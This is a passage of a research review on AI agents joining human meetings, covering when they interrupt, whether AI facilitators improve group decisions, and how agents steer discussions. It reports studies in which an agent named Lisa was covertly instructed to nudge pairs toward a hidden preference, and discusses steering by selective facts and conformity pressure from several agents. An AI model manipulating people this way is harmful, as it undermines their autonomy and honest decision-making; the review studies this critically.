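Oh and colleagues tested the stopping rule by talking over Jarvis 54 times. It stopped 51 times, typically about half a second after detecting speech. In the other three cases, the software did not register the interruption as sustained speech. With the rule turned off, Jarvis finished its answer every time.

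### Choosing a channel

Jarvis can also raise its hand in Zoom and wait for someone to say "go ahead". If nobody does within 60 seconds, it lowers its hand and discards the message. Of the 23 participants in the live sessions, ten preferred the raised hand, five preferred that Jarvis speak directly, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where a higher score means less intrusive, direct speech scored 3.57 and the raised hand 4.70. Participants always tried direct speech first, so the raised hand may have scored higher partly because they were getting used to the agent. The researcher leading the session also called on Jarvis, but a busy chair might not notice its hand.

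Half of the waits for permission to speak were longer than 6.5 seconds, and a tenth were longer than 50 seconds, because people let the current speaker finish. In most cases where Jarvis repeated a fact that a participant had just supplied, the participant had supplied it during one of these waits. However, Oh and colleagues argue that a raised hand lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment it may cause. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to have Jarvis correct them repeatedly.

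While its hand was raised, Jarvis displayed its pending answer on screen. Participants sometimes read it and stated the fact themselves before Jarvis could speak, so text may be enough for a short fact. When Jarvis did speak, 21 of the 23 participants wanted it to show the cited source as text too, and participants found the discussion no harder to follow when it did.

Text on its own is easy to miss. Chen, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Are We On Track?*, showed 15 employees of a technology company recordings of their own meetings with two prototypes added. One was a side panel that continuously linked the topics under discussion to the meeting's goals. The other was a pop-up question about whether the discussion was still on track, with a vote on whether to talk about it. Six employees said they overlooked or ignored the panel. Four said the pop-up broke the flow of the discussion, and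 five felt pressure to respond. Some pop-up questions about the meeting's goal appeared just after the team had settled it. The employees were imagining how they would react in a live meeting, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

They also disagreed about who should see a prompt. A public prompt can bring everyone back to the subject, but six of the eleven employees who were not managers feared that it would single them out for going off topic. Several of the 15 suggested sending prompts first to the organiser, who could decide whether to involve the group. That would reduce interruptions, but three of the four managers worried that junior colleagues would have even less say if only managers made this decision.

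A private message avoids correcting someone in public, but the recipient may not act on it. In the conference call, Tom could read that the accounts show $52,000 and still let the group continue with $40,000.

### Asking before intervening

The agent that told the chair that Priya seemed frustrated could have asked her first. Houtti and colleagues found that people strongly prefer an agent that asks first. They began by inviting nine people to design an AI co-host that would help everyone take part in meetings, and the designs consistently had it check with people before acting. The researchers developed these ideas into a sequence in which the co-host observes the meeting, asks the people concerned, and only then intervenes.

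They tested the co-host with 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which it joined. Each group ranked 15 items by importance for surviving on a lifeboat. The co-host measured only how long each person spoke. It privately asked those who had spoken less than average whether they felt able to express themselves, whether other members had inhibited them and whether they had any anonymous advice for the host. If the answers suggested a problem, it privately sent the host a chart of speaking times and some suggestions. If someone said other members had inhibited them, it also told the person who had talked most to leave more room for others.

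Almost everyone the researchers interviewed wanted the co-host to ask before it intervened. One reason was accuracy, since a quiet person may be content, and a mistaken message to the host could make things worse for them. Better inference would not remove the objection, though. Even when the researchers told interviewees to assume that the co-host could read their internal states perfectly, they still wanted it to ask. One said, "I like retaining agency", and another did not want it to notify the host without checking first.

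Asking questions also has drawbacks, though they were small in this test. Of the 17 people who received questions, four found the co-host distracting and ten did not. People also tired of answering. Fourteen answered at least one question, seven answered all three, and only one wrote any advice for the host.

The feedback achieved little. Of the three dominant speakers interviewed, two had not looked at the messages. The third had read them but thought their own behavior was already fair to the others, while someone in the same meeting was frustrated that people left so little time for discussion. Hosts did look at the feedback but found reasons to discount it. One host, who had done 69% of the talking, reasoned that a quiet member would have spoken up if they had anything to say. That host's group finished the task in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28.

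Some of the co-host's criticism may have deserved to be dismissed. In the first five groups with the co-host, its rules triggered critical feedback only twice, once because a participant had entered an answer by mistake, so in the other two groups the researchers sent the feedback regardless of what the quiet members had answered. One member who had spoken for only ten seconds in the first eight minutes later said they had not needed to add anything.

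Houtti and colleagues think the feedback failed mainly because an AI exerts little social pressure. They cite earlier research in which a shared display of speaking times led dominant speakers to talk less. People prefer private feedback because it spares them embarrassment, but the prospect of embarrassment may be what changes behaviour. The researchers suggest warning recipients that private feedback will become public if they ignore it, or telling them that the co-host is acting for another member. They tested neither idea, and in a group of four the second would make it easy to guess who had complained.

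Members of groups with the co-host still rated communication in their meetings more highly. The result was similar when the researchers left out groups that had received critical feedback from it, so they suspect a placebo effect. The researchers also treated members of the same group as independent in their statistics, which makes the evidence from 12 groups look stronger than it is. An agent can apparently make people feel better about a meeting without changing their behavior.

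### The cost of interrupting and the cost of silence

A 25-word correction takes about ten seconds to say. On a call with six people, that adds up to a minute of working time, which is well spent if it prevents a $12,000 mistake in a budget. Losing the train of thought is probably a bigger problem, though much harder to measure, and it grows with each interruption. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), people who brainstormed with an agent called Koala in the chat program Slack preferred working with it but felt overwhelmed by its unrequested contributions. People can hold an agent back by talking to it, as participants in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) did with "Hold up, Lisa", but this also interrupts the conversation.

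Staying silent can also do harm, because errors may go uncorrected. In the live sessions with Jarvis, participants themselves corrected few of the errors. This probably understates how well groups correct themselves, because many of the planted errors concerned details that few readers would remember, and Jarvis may have spoken up before a participant could.

No single setting is likely to suit everyone. Of the 23 participants, 14 thought Jarvis intervened about the right amount, five too much and four too little. Oh and colleagues also compared a version that spoke after detecting a problem once with one that waited for three detections. The first version decided to intervene 40 times and the second 20 times, but participants showed no clear preference in their ratings.

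How long an agent should wait to flag an error depends on when the error starts to matter, such as when a group is about to approve a budget based on it. The models in PITCH spoke up early far more often than late, so an agent in a typed chat usually has some time to wait. It has less time in a spoken meeting, because it must also find an opening before the group moves on.

Chen and colleagues propose matching the strength of an intervention to the need for it. One of their participants thought the AI could let a group drift for three minutes but should step in if the drift went on for long. Similarly, an agent could post the $52,000 in the chat when Tom gives his figure, and raise its hand only if the group is about to approve the budget without reading the message. Chen and colleagues based their proposal on interviews and did not test it in a live meeting.

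## Whether groups decide better with an agent present

Researchers cannot easily measure whether an agent improves a group's decisions in an ordinary meeting, because they do not know what the group would have decided without it and often cannot tell whether the decision was right. Most therefore use tasks with a known best answer, usually the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if each member shares facts that the others do not have.

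### The hidden-profile task

Suppose three of the colleagues planning the staff conference have to choose between two hotels, the Park and the Harbour, and every advantage counts equally.

| Who | Known advantages of the Park | Known advantages of the Harbour | Better choice on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Cheap, central | Step-free access | Park, 2 to 1 |
| Priya | Cheap, central | Free cancellation | Park, 2 to 1 |
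| Sam | Cheap, central | Room for everyone | Park, 2 to 1 |
| All three together | Cheap, central | Step-free access, free cancellation, room for everyone | Harbour, 3 to 2 |

If they vote straight away, the Park wins unanimously. If two of them each share what only they know about the Harbour, the hotels tie. The Harbour wins only if all three do so.

Groups often fail at such tasks. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a model that gives three reasons. Groups tend to compare preferences instead of facts, so they may settle on the Park before anyone mentions step-free access. They also talk more about facts that everyone already has, partly because more people can bring them up. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a fact known to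 only one person will come up 40% of the time. Finally, people give less weight to a fact that nobody else can confirm, such as one that only Tom knows.

An agent could help without knowing anything about hotels. It could ask quiet members what they know, keep a list of the facts mentioned so far, or question a quick agreement.

### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups decide better with an agent present, using 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers, who spent ten minutes in a typed chat choosing one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each member received 14 or 15 of the 30. With one point added for each favourable fact and one subtracted for each unfavourable one, Eldoron was the best choice with 6 points, followed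 by Myloria with 2 and Cragnio with 0. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five had reason to favour Myloria at first.

Some groups had no help, and some saw an opening message that encouraged them to share everything they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant with no special training or the language model GPT-4o. The core instructions for both were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it.

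| Help | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 31% |
| Opening message | 1.3 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

GPT-4o was the only form of help that significantly increased the number of facts mentioned. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, which may be why more people contributed. Some participants liked being addressed directly, while one felt singled out.

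The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, and the groups with GPT-4o did slightly worse than those with no help. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of −23 to +6 percentage points for GPT-4o's effect, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Many groups had the facts they needed but didn't use them. If every group with GPT-4o had added up the points for the facts its members mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Only 23% did, so at least 40% chose another city although the facts in their own chat favoured Eldoron. Across all the groups, facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. One possible reason is that everyone began by preferring Myloria, and this preference kept affecting how they judged new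 facts.

Some groups may also have had sensible reasons to disagree with the scoring. It gives an easy-to-use transport system the same weight as comfortable breezes, and a group choosing a host city might not. Alsobay and colleagues accept that their scoring rests on strong assumptions and use it as a benchmark. They also note that groups do much better at such tasks when every member has all the facts from the start, which suggests that the scoring isn't the whole problem.

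### A facilitator that did improve decisions

A later experiment had a much better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional. Everyone knew four of the ratings for each candidate, and each member alone knew two more. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, which were distributed as follows:

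| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that posted to the whole group, and in the rest, each member had one that sent them private messages. All the facilitators used GPT-5 and could intervene in three ways: by summarizing the ratings discussed so far, by nudging someone who had contributed little, or by playing devil's advocate for a rival candidate.

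The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, it followed this procedure:

1. GPT-5 scored each kind of intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. Its instructions called for a higher score for a nudge if someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, for example, and for devil's advocate if everyone had agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. They called for a lower score if the same kind of intervention had appeared recently.
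2. If the highest score was 70 or less, the facilitator stayed silent.
3. If it was above 70, a separate call to GPT-5 wrote the message.
4. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again with the updated chat.

Groups chose the right candidate 32.6% of the time without a facilitator and 56.5% of the time with one, whether its messages were private or public (26 of 46 groups in each case). Pooling the private and public groups gives a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of roughly 7 to 41 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but could be modest or very large. Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups, about a quarter of those they recruited, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote. They had registered this rule in advance, but it could still bias the result if the facilitator affected who dropped out.

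The public and private facilitators seem to have changed the conversation in different ways. Groups with the public facilitator mentioned more of the privately held ratings for the right candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without a facilitator). Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which is not a significant increase. But they repeated commonly known facts only about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after adjusting for how much they discussed. With both versions, participants wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice.

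Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members in each group had enough facts by the end, from their own sheet and the chat, to see that A had the most exceptional ratings. The next table combines their categories and shows how many groups then chose A.

| Members with enough facts to identify A | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Public facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
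| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Fewer groups reached the bottom row with private facilitators than with no facilitator (13 versus 18), yet more groups chose correctly, so better sharing of facts can't explain the improvement in these groups. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private message may help people take a fact seriously when it goes against their first preference, but they did not test this.

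The facilitators may have increased correct decisions simply by making groups more likely to agree. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.1 times as high with a facilitator. Suppose that 60% of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously (an invented figure). Multiplying the odds by 4.1 would raise this to 86%. If the same share of unanimous groups chose A, correct decisions would rise from 32.6% to about 47%, more than half of the measured gain, without any improvement in the groups' judgement. Helping groups agree can be valuable in itself, but it will also lead some groups to agree on the wrong answer.

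### Why the two experiments disagree

The difference is probably not due to chance, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap. But the experiments differed in so many ways that its cause is hard to identify.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it intervened | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When a score passed 70 |
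| What it did | Drew people out, kept track of pros and cons | Summaries, nudges, devil's advocate |
| What it knew | The chat, who was present and the time left | The chat and which attributes members held, but not the ratings |
| Members' first preferences | All for the same wrong option | One each, including the right one |
| Length of discussion | Ten minutes | At least five minutes, typically about eight |
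| Pay | $3.75 for everyone | $2.80, plus $1.50 each for a correct decision |
| What counted as correct | Most members reported the right choice | All three voted for the right choice |

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better because it targeted three known causes of failure and intervened only when the conversation seemed to need it. This is plausible, since a devil's advocate message challenges how a group is weighing its facts, and GPT-4o's instructions in the earlier experiment included nothing similar. But in the later experiment, every group with a facilitator could receive all three kinds of message, so the results can't show which kind helped, or whether the same messages on a fixed schedule would have worked just as well.

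The facilitator's knowledge of who knew what may also have mattered. Córdova and colleagues' instructions for the public facilitator listed each member's private attributes, for example "Funding, Interdisciplinarity", so it could ask the right person about funding even though it did not know the ratings. An agent in a real meeting might know that Sam works in finance, but it would rarely have such a precise list of what only Sam knows.

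The tasks may matter at least as much as the facilitators. In the city task, all five members began with a preference for Myloria, so a group could agree at once and see no need for more discussion. In the hiring task, each member began with a different favourite, so the group had to discuss its disagreement, and one member already had a reason to argue for the right answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their task would be harder if members began with the same preference. Their participants also knew the rule for identifying the right candidate and earned more if the group followed it, so a group only had to count once the facts were in the chat.

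Neither experiment tested these explanations against each other. The most informative next step would be to swap the facilitators between the two tasks. If GPT-5 with a devil's advocate also failed to help groups that all began by favouring Myloria, the task would be the more likely explanation. Alsobay and colleagues have released their data and software, which should make this fairly easy to try.

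It is also unclear whether an AI facilitator is better than a human one. In the city task, GPT-4o drew out more facts than the human facilitators, but those facilitators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals, and many had probably never facilitated anything. The experiment by Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators.

### Agents that bring their own facts

The facilitators in both experiments could work only with what the members said. An agent that contributes to the discussion can add facts of its own, so its benefit depends on which facts it has. Zercher and colleagues tested this with 81 teams of students who met face to face and had up to half an hour to choose a pilot for an airline. Some teams could also use a laptop to chat with Alex, an AI team member based on ChatGPT. In one version, Alex had all the facts the researchers had divided among the students.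 In the other, it had only one member's share, and two students held the rest.

Teams made more accurate decisions with the fully informed Alex than without AI. With the partly informed Alex, they did no better than teams without AI, although it had facts they needed and could not get elsewhere. Zercher and colleagues found that these teams mistrusted Alex and were more critical of its information. The students could compare much of the fully informed Alex's information with what they had memorised before the discussion, but nobody could confirm the facts that only the partly informed Alex had. People react in much the same way to a colleague who is the only one to know something.

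The partly informed version is probably closer to most workplaces. Company documents rarely contain everything the people in a meeting know, and an agent with all the relevant facts could often recommend an answer without discussion. A source that people can open, like the cited passages Jarvis displays, might reduce the mistrust, but Zercher and colleagues did not test this.

Scout gets new facts in a different way, by searching the web during typed discussions among baseball fans. Schumann and colleagues had groups of four or five forecast 34 Major League Baseball games. Half the questions were about which team would win and by how much, and half were about whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. Half the groups had Scout for each question, and the groups swapped for the next one, so the same people made forecasts both with and without it.

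The researchers placed each group's forecast on a scale from −2 to +2 and measured its distance from the result. With Scout, the average error on winners was 0.22 points lower, a reduction of 25% (p = 0.006). Leaving out ties, the groups picked the winner in 76% of forecasts with Scout and 60% without it. On total runs, the error was 0.11 points higher with Scout, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

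Schumann and colleagues think that Scout helps people who already know something about a question and does little for those who are guessing. This fits the groups' poor forecasts of total runs, which were 45% correct without Scout. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the evidence that Scout worked better on one kind of question than the other is weak. Finding a significant effect on one kind and not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The direct test of the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and the effect on winners was no longer significant in that combined analysis (p = 0.073).

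Several groups forecast each game, so the 116 forecasts of winners cover far fewer games, and a few surprising results could have a large effect. The comparison groups had no source of fresh information built into their chat, so the experiment can't separate the value of a proactive agent from that of looking things up. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes both Scout and the chat platform, and the platform's software estimated each group's forecast from what its members wrote. The result may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

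### When there is no right answer

Many real decisions, such as how to divide a budget, have no answer that a researcher can mark as correct. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured agreement. In its two studies, 879 participants in groups of three had five minutes to discuss in a typed chat how to divide real donations among three charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. In the larger study, every group tried two kinds of AI facilitator and also held a discussion without one.

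The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps partly because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. In the hiring task, by contrast, members began with different favourites, and an AI facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the chats, Parisi and colleagues found that members shared turns no more equally with a facilitator than without one, and wrote slightly less (14 messages per discussion, down from 15). In the Scout study, too, 77% of those surveyed thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent, although it brought no measurable benefit on questions about total runs, which made up half of the set. A company that judges a meeting agent by asking employees whether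 they like it could easily conclude that it improves decisions when it doesn't.

### Evidence from real teams

The experiments by Alsobay, Córdova, Schumann and their colleagues all put strangers into a typed chat for about ten minutes or less, with no boss and no shared history. An agent could be more or less useful in a real team. Colleagues often know who to ask about what, which leaves less for an agent to do. But a junior employee may keep quiet about a fact that contradicts the manager, and a public nudge to speak could put that person in an awkward position. A long summary would also be more disruptive in speech than in a chat.

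There are still few field studies of agents in teams, and the most relevant ones don't measure whether decisions improve. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), the largest, examines a proactive agent that Google had placed in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 of its teams. Over five months, the agent produced more than 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews show what can go right or wrong but not how often.

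Opinions of the agent were sharply divided. One person called it a "lifesaver" for some of the work around projects, while others had to manage or ignore it. It worked fairly well when the problem was visible in the messages. For example, it suggested that two people dominating a 1,500-person channel move to a side thread, and a colleague thought it handled this nicely.

The agent did worse when it had to understand what people were doing. It treated old notes as current and commented on documents to flag contradictions that were only differences between successive drafts. One participant said these comments took up many developers' time one morning. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. Agents in short experiments have little chance to make these mistakes, because the task involves no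 old documents or hierarchy.

The agent also treated healthy debate as conflict. One participant said it would propose a meeting when people were only adding points of view. Another noted that somebody then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had wanted. This could harm decisions, because a group with a hidden profile needs people to keep bringing up facts that don't fit. An agent that tries to smooth over disagreement would do the opposite of Córdova and colleagues' devil's advocate.

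A smaller study, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared a laboratory with a workplace. It used an agent called Emily, which was built to act before and after meetings because feedback during the meeting had done little to change how dominant speakers behaved in the 2025 test of a virtual co-host. After a meeting, Emily privately asks each person for feedback on the others. Before the next meeting, it passes the feedback on anonymously, asks the recipient to set a goal, such as leaving room for others to speak, and then asks them to recall a time when they fell short of it. The idea is that people who notice a gap between their values and their behaviour will try to close it.

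In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups of existing colleagues shared speaking time more equally when they used Emily, and the quality of their meetings improved. The researchers then tried Emily for three weeks at a consulting firm with about 60 employees. Among the ten people who completed the study, they found no significant change in communication, discussion quality, efficiency, teamwork or the influence of status. The study could have missed a real improvement because so few people completed it and ratings were already high without Emily.

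The interviews suggest some reasons why the laboratory result might not carry over. People rushed through the conversation with Emily because they had work to do, and several thought that questions about inclusion didn't suit a quick daily check-in that often had only two people present. Only four of the ten gave any feedback, compared with 20 of 28 in the laboratory, and only one of the four offered a substantive criticism. Junior employees liked the idea of criticising senior colleagues without a confrontation, but senior staff worried that people would never learn to give criticism themselves. Some participants found Emily useful for thinking about their own behaviour, but it did little of what its designers had intended for the group.

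Evidence from managers is more positive but rests on their own opinions. Researchers observed more than 100 managers in groups of three or four, and two-thirds of the managers thought AI had improved the quality of their work, according to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership. As the charity and baseball studies show, the work may or may not have been better.

The best measurements of performance in a company come from a field experiment in which people used AI as a tool, not as a participant in the conversation. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) assigned 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it, but Córdova and colleagues point out that teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.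 At least on this task, AI did more to make up for a missing colleague than to improve a team's work.

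## How an agent can steer a discussion

An agent can change what a group decides without stating an opinion, through the facts it brings up, what it keeps in its summaries, whom it prompts, and when it announces that the group agrees. Its place on the screen affects how people respond to all of these.

### Facts that favour one side

Schumann and colleagues write that they did not design Scout, the agent that looked up facts for baseball fans, "to offer an opinion that could sway the decision", only to supply evidence and reasoning. But the conversation they chose to print shows that a fact can have much the same effect. The group had doubted San Francisco's pitching. After Scout reported that the team's pitcher had been in good form recently, the group's preference for Boston shrank, and it settled on a Boston win by one or two runs (Boston won by two).

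Scout may well have improved this forecast, since the group got both the winner and the margin right. Its message still favored one side, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge when they describe the fact as sound reasoning for picking San Francisco, though an agent whose facts could never change a forecast would be of little use. Nobody reran the discussion without the message, so the group might have shifted anyway.

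An agent could strongly sway someone just by choosing which facts to mention, even if every statement is true and would pass a check against its source. Suppose two conference venues have five equally strong advantages each, and learning of any one of them doubles the odds that a colleague will prefer that venue. Someone who knew all ten would be undecided. If the agent mentions three advantages of the first venue and none of the second, a colleague who takes these for a fair sample goes from even odds of preferring the first venue to odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

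So an agent that supplies only facts can steer a discussion. It may still be even-handed if it is equally likely to report facts that support either side. Checking this would require examining many conversations and counting the relevant facts the agent left out as well as those it used. Schumann and colleagues report no such count.

An agent also directs a group's attention to whatever it mentions. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle by video for 40 minutes. At fixed intervals, a voice called the Puzzle Master gave recorded hints, some useful and some not. It could not respond to anyone. Teams generally did not trust it, and 77% of participants did not consider it a member of the team, but the teams still talked more about whichever part of the puzzle it had just mentioned.

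Some teams also adopted the agent's vocabulary. The share of mentions that used its term for a central part of the puzzle rose by about 15 percentage points when a human-sounding voice gave useful hints, but did not rise when a robotic voice gave useless ones. A puzzle master usually knows the answer, so the teams had some reason to follow up its hints even if they were sceptical. But people may trust a meeting agent with access to company files in the same way, and its reminder about travel costs could take up ten minutes that the group would otherwise have spent discussing the venue.

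### Summaries, prompts and announced agreement

Córdova and colleagues print the full instructions for the facilitator that improved decisions in their hiring task. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, and its instructions prohibited it from judging which attributes mattered more. It could still affect which candidate seemed to be ahead.

The facilitator's instructions were to summarize by tallying how many exceptional, good and average ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. A tally gives teaching and citations equal weight, which was the rule for finding the right candidate in this experiment, so the facilitator did some of the group's counting. On a real hiring committee, equal weighting would be contested. A tally also covers only what people have said so far. The ratings that everyone knew from the start included two exceptional ones for candidate C and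 one each for A and B, so an accurate early summary would have put C in the lead, even though A was the right choice.

Whom the facilitator prompts next could then change which option leads. Suppose it calls on one member, who shares everything that only they know, and the group stops there. A leads if it calls on member 1, B if it calls on member 2, and C if it calls on member 3. The facilitator picked people who had contributed little, but its instructions gave failing to mention specific attributes as an example of not contributing. It might therefore have counted someone who had questioned the whole shortlist as not contributing.

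When the facilitator played devil's advocate, it had to state the group's current consensus, choose a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that choice. Because there were three candidates, it decided which of the other two got a second hearing. Stating a consensus can also help create one, because a member who is still unsure learns that the others have apparently decided. Groups with a facilitator wrote more messages of agreement, but nobody tested whether stating the consensus was the reason.

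An agent can use the same methods to protect a minority. Chiang, Lu and colleagues presented an AI devil's advocate for group decisions in 2024. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports how junior group members responded to such an agent. One member felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

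### The agent's place on the screen

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, 18 pairs of people who already knew each other held spoken discussions by video with Lisa, an agent with a cartoon appearance that ran on GPT-4o. They played consultants to a school and had 12 to 15 minutes for each of three tasks: inventing pizzas, planning a course on global citizenship and setting priorities for a school on Mars. The researchers gave one member of each pair a strong preference and the other a flexible one. Lisa also had a preference, and instructions to nudge the pair towards it, but the participants didn't know this. Each pair used a different layout for each task:

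| Layout | Where Lisa appeared | How Lisa could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At the table, as prominent as the people | It could speak during a lull or raise a hand |
| Peripheral | Smaller, outside the table | It could only raise a hand until someone clicked to bring it in; anyone could send it out again |
| Breakout | Not in the shared room | Each person could consult it in a private room; it could not hear the main discussion |

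People tended to treat Lisa as a coworker. They invited it to speak when the conversation slowed and asked it to check ideas they already agreed on, which gave it more chances to promote its preference. Some said they criticised it more politely than they would have in private because their partner was watching. But having a partner there also helped people resist. Most direct challenges came from the person with the strong preference, and their partner would then start to question Lisa too.

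Pairs in the peripheral layout often came up with ideas before bringing Lisa in, and it then mostly reworked those ideas. They could remove Lisa, but most pairs kept it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when they were visibly frustrated. Removing it required a click and sometimes some negotiation between the participants, as when one asked, "Why'd you kick her out?"

Lisa's influence was hardest to notice in the private rooms. One participant planning the citizenship course asked about cooking as a way to build kinship. Lisa praised the idea and suggested that students trace where each ingredient came from, which suited its hidden preference for teaching about the world as one interconnected system. Another pair agreed on cultural experiences, consulted Lisa separately, and came back talking about trade. Participants seem to have taken such suggestions as support for their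 own ideas. They also used the private rooms to collect arguments against each other and reported back selectively.

Lisa also affected which of the two people was heard. It tended to side with the person who had the strong preference, apparently because that person's views took up more of the conversation. This person often noticed the imbalance and made room for the other. One participant with a strong preference worried that their partner's ideas were losing out to "me and this AI thing".

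The study varied Lisa's visibility and the participants' control together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also included no discussions without Lisa. The researchers traced Lisa's influence through transcripts and interviews, but didn't measure how far the final recommendations moved towards its preference. Participants rated Lisa's influence on their decisions about equally in all three layouts. The influence may have been equal, but the exchanges in the private rooms suggest that people are poor judges of how much Lisa influences them.

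### Agents that take a side

In other experiments, the AI openly took a position. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 29 who talked to a balanced one. An older result suggests that agents have less influence when other people are present. According to the review *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), in debates that included both people and AI agents, people were six times as likely as the agents to influence one another's opinions. Those agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer ones may be more persuasive.

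Several agents can exert more pressure than one agent making the same arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people each discuss two issues, one of them self-driving cars, with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same in each case but were divided among the agents. When three agents disagreed with a person, that person's opinion moved towards theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one agent, it moved 0.16 points away. Five agents shifted opinions no further than three, but the share of people who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant briefly felt like an outsider on reading that three named agents all agreed.

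On both topics, people felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, but the number of agents affected how far opinions moved on only one topic. Each person was also alone with the agents, so no colleague could back them up. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with robots, which found conflicting results on whether people conform to machines at all.

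Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in one sentence and earned more the closer their descriptions were. Since no description was correct, the final wording shows whose language prevailed. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they seemed to adapt to the people, though with only three agents this could be chance. When agents made up a third, the people adapted to them more than they adapted to the people. The group with three-quarters agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", while the group with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". People in the group with mostly agents also agreed less with the description they ended up using.

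Chen, Liu and colleagues put the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary at 60.7% when agents were a third of the group. Their formula adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% means an equal contribution per head, although they call the figure a share of the words. By this measure, each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person (0.607 ÷ 0.393 ≈ 1.5).

Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group for each mix of people and agents, so some of the differences may come from the particular people in each group. The task also gave nobody a reason to defend a description. A six-person call with one shared agent has about the same share of agents as the group in which they made up an eighth. If all six people brought an assistant that could speak, half of those present would be agents.

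A change of opinion alone doesn't show whether an agent has helped people think or steered them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected with an AI before a group discussion had changed their opinions by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale by the time it began, compared with 0.24 for people who had not. Their opinions then changed less during the discussion (0.55 points, compared with 0.70). The researchers acknowledge that the early change could be constructive reflection or "undesirable AI steering".

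### Who writes the instructions

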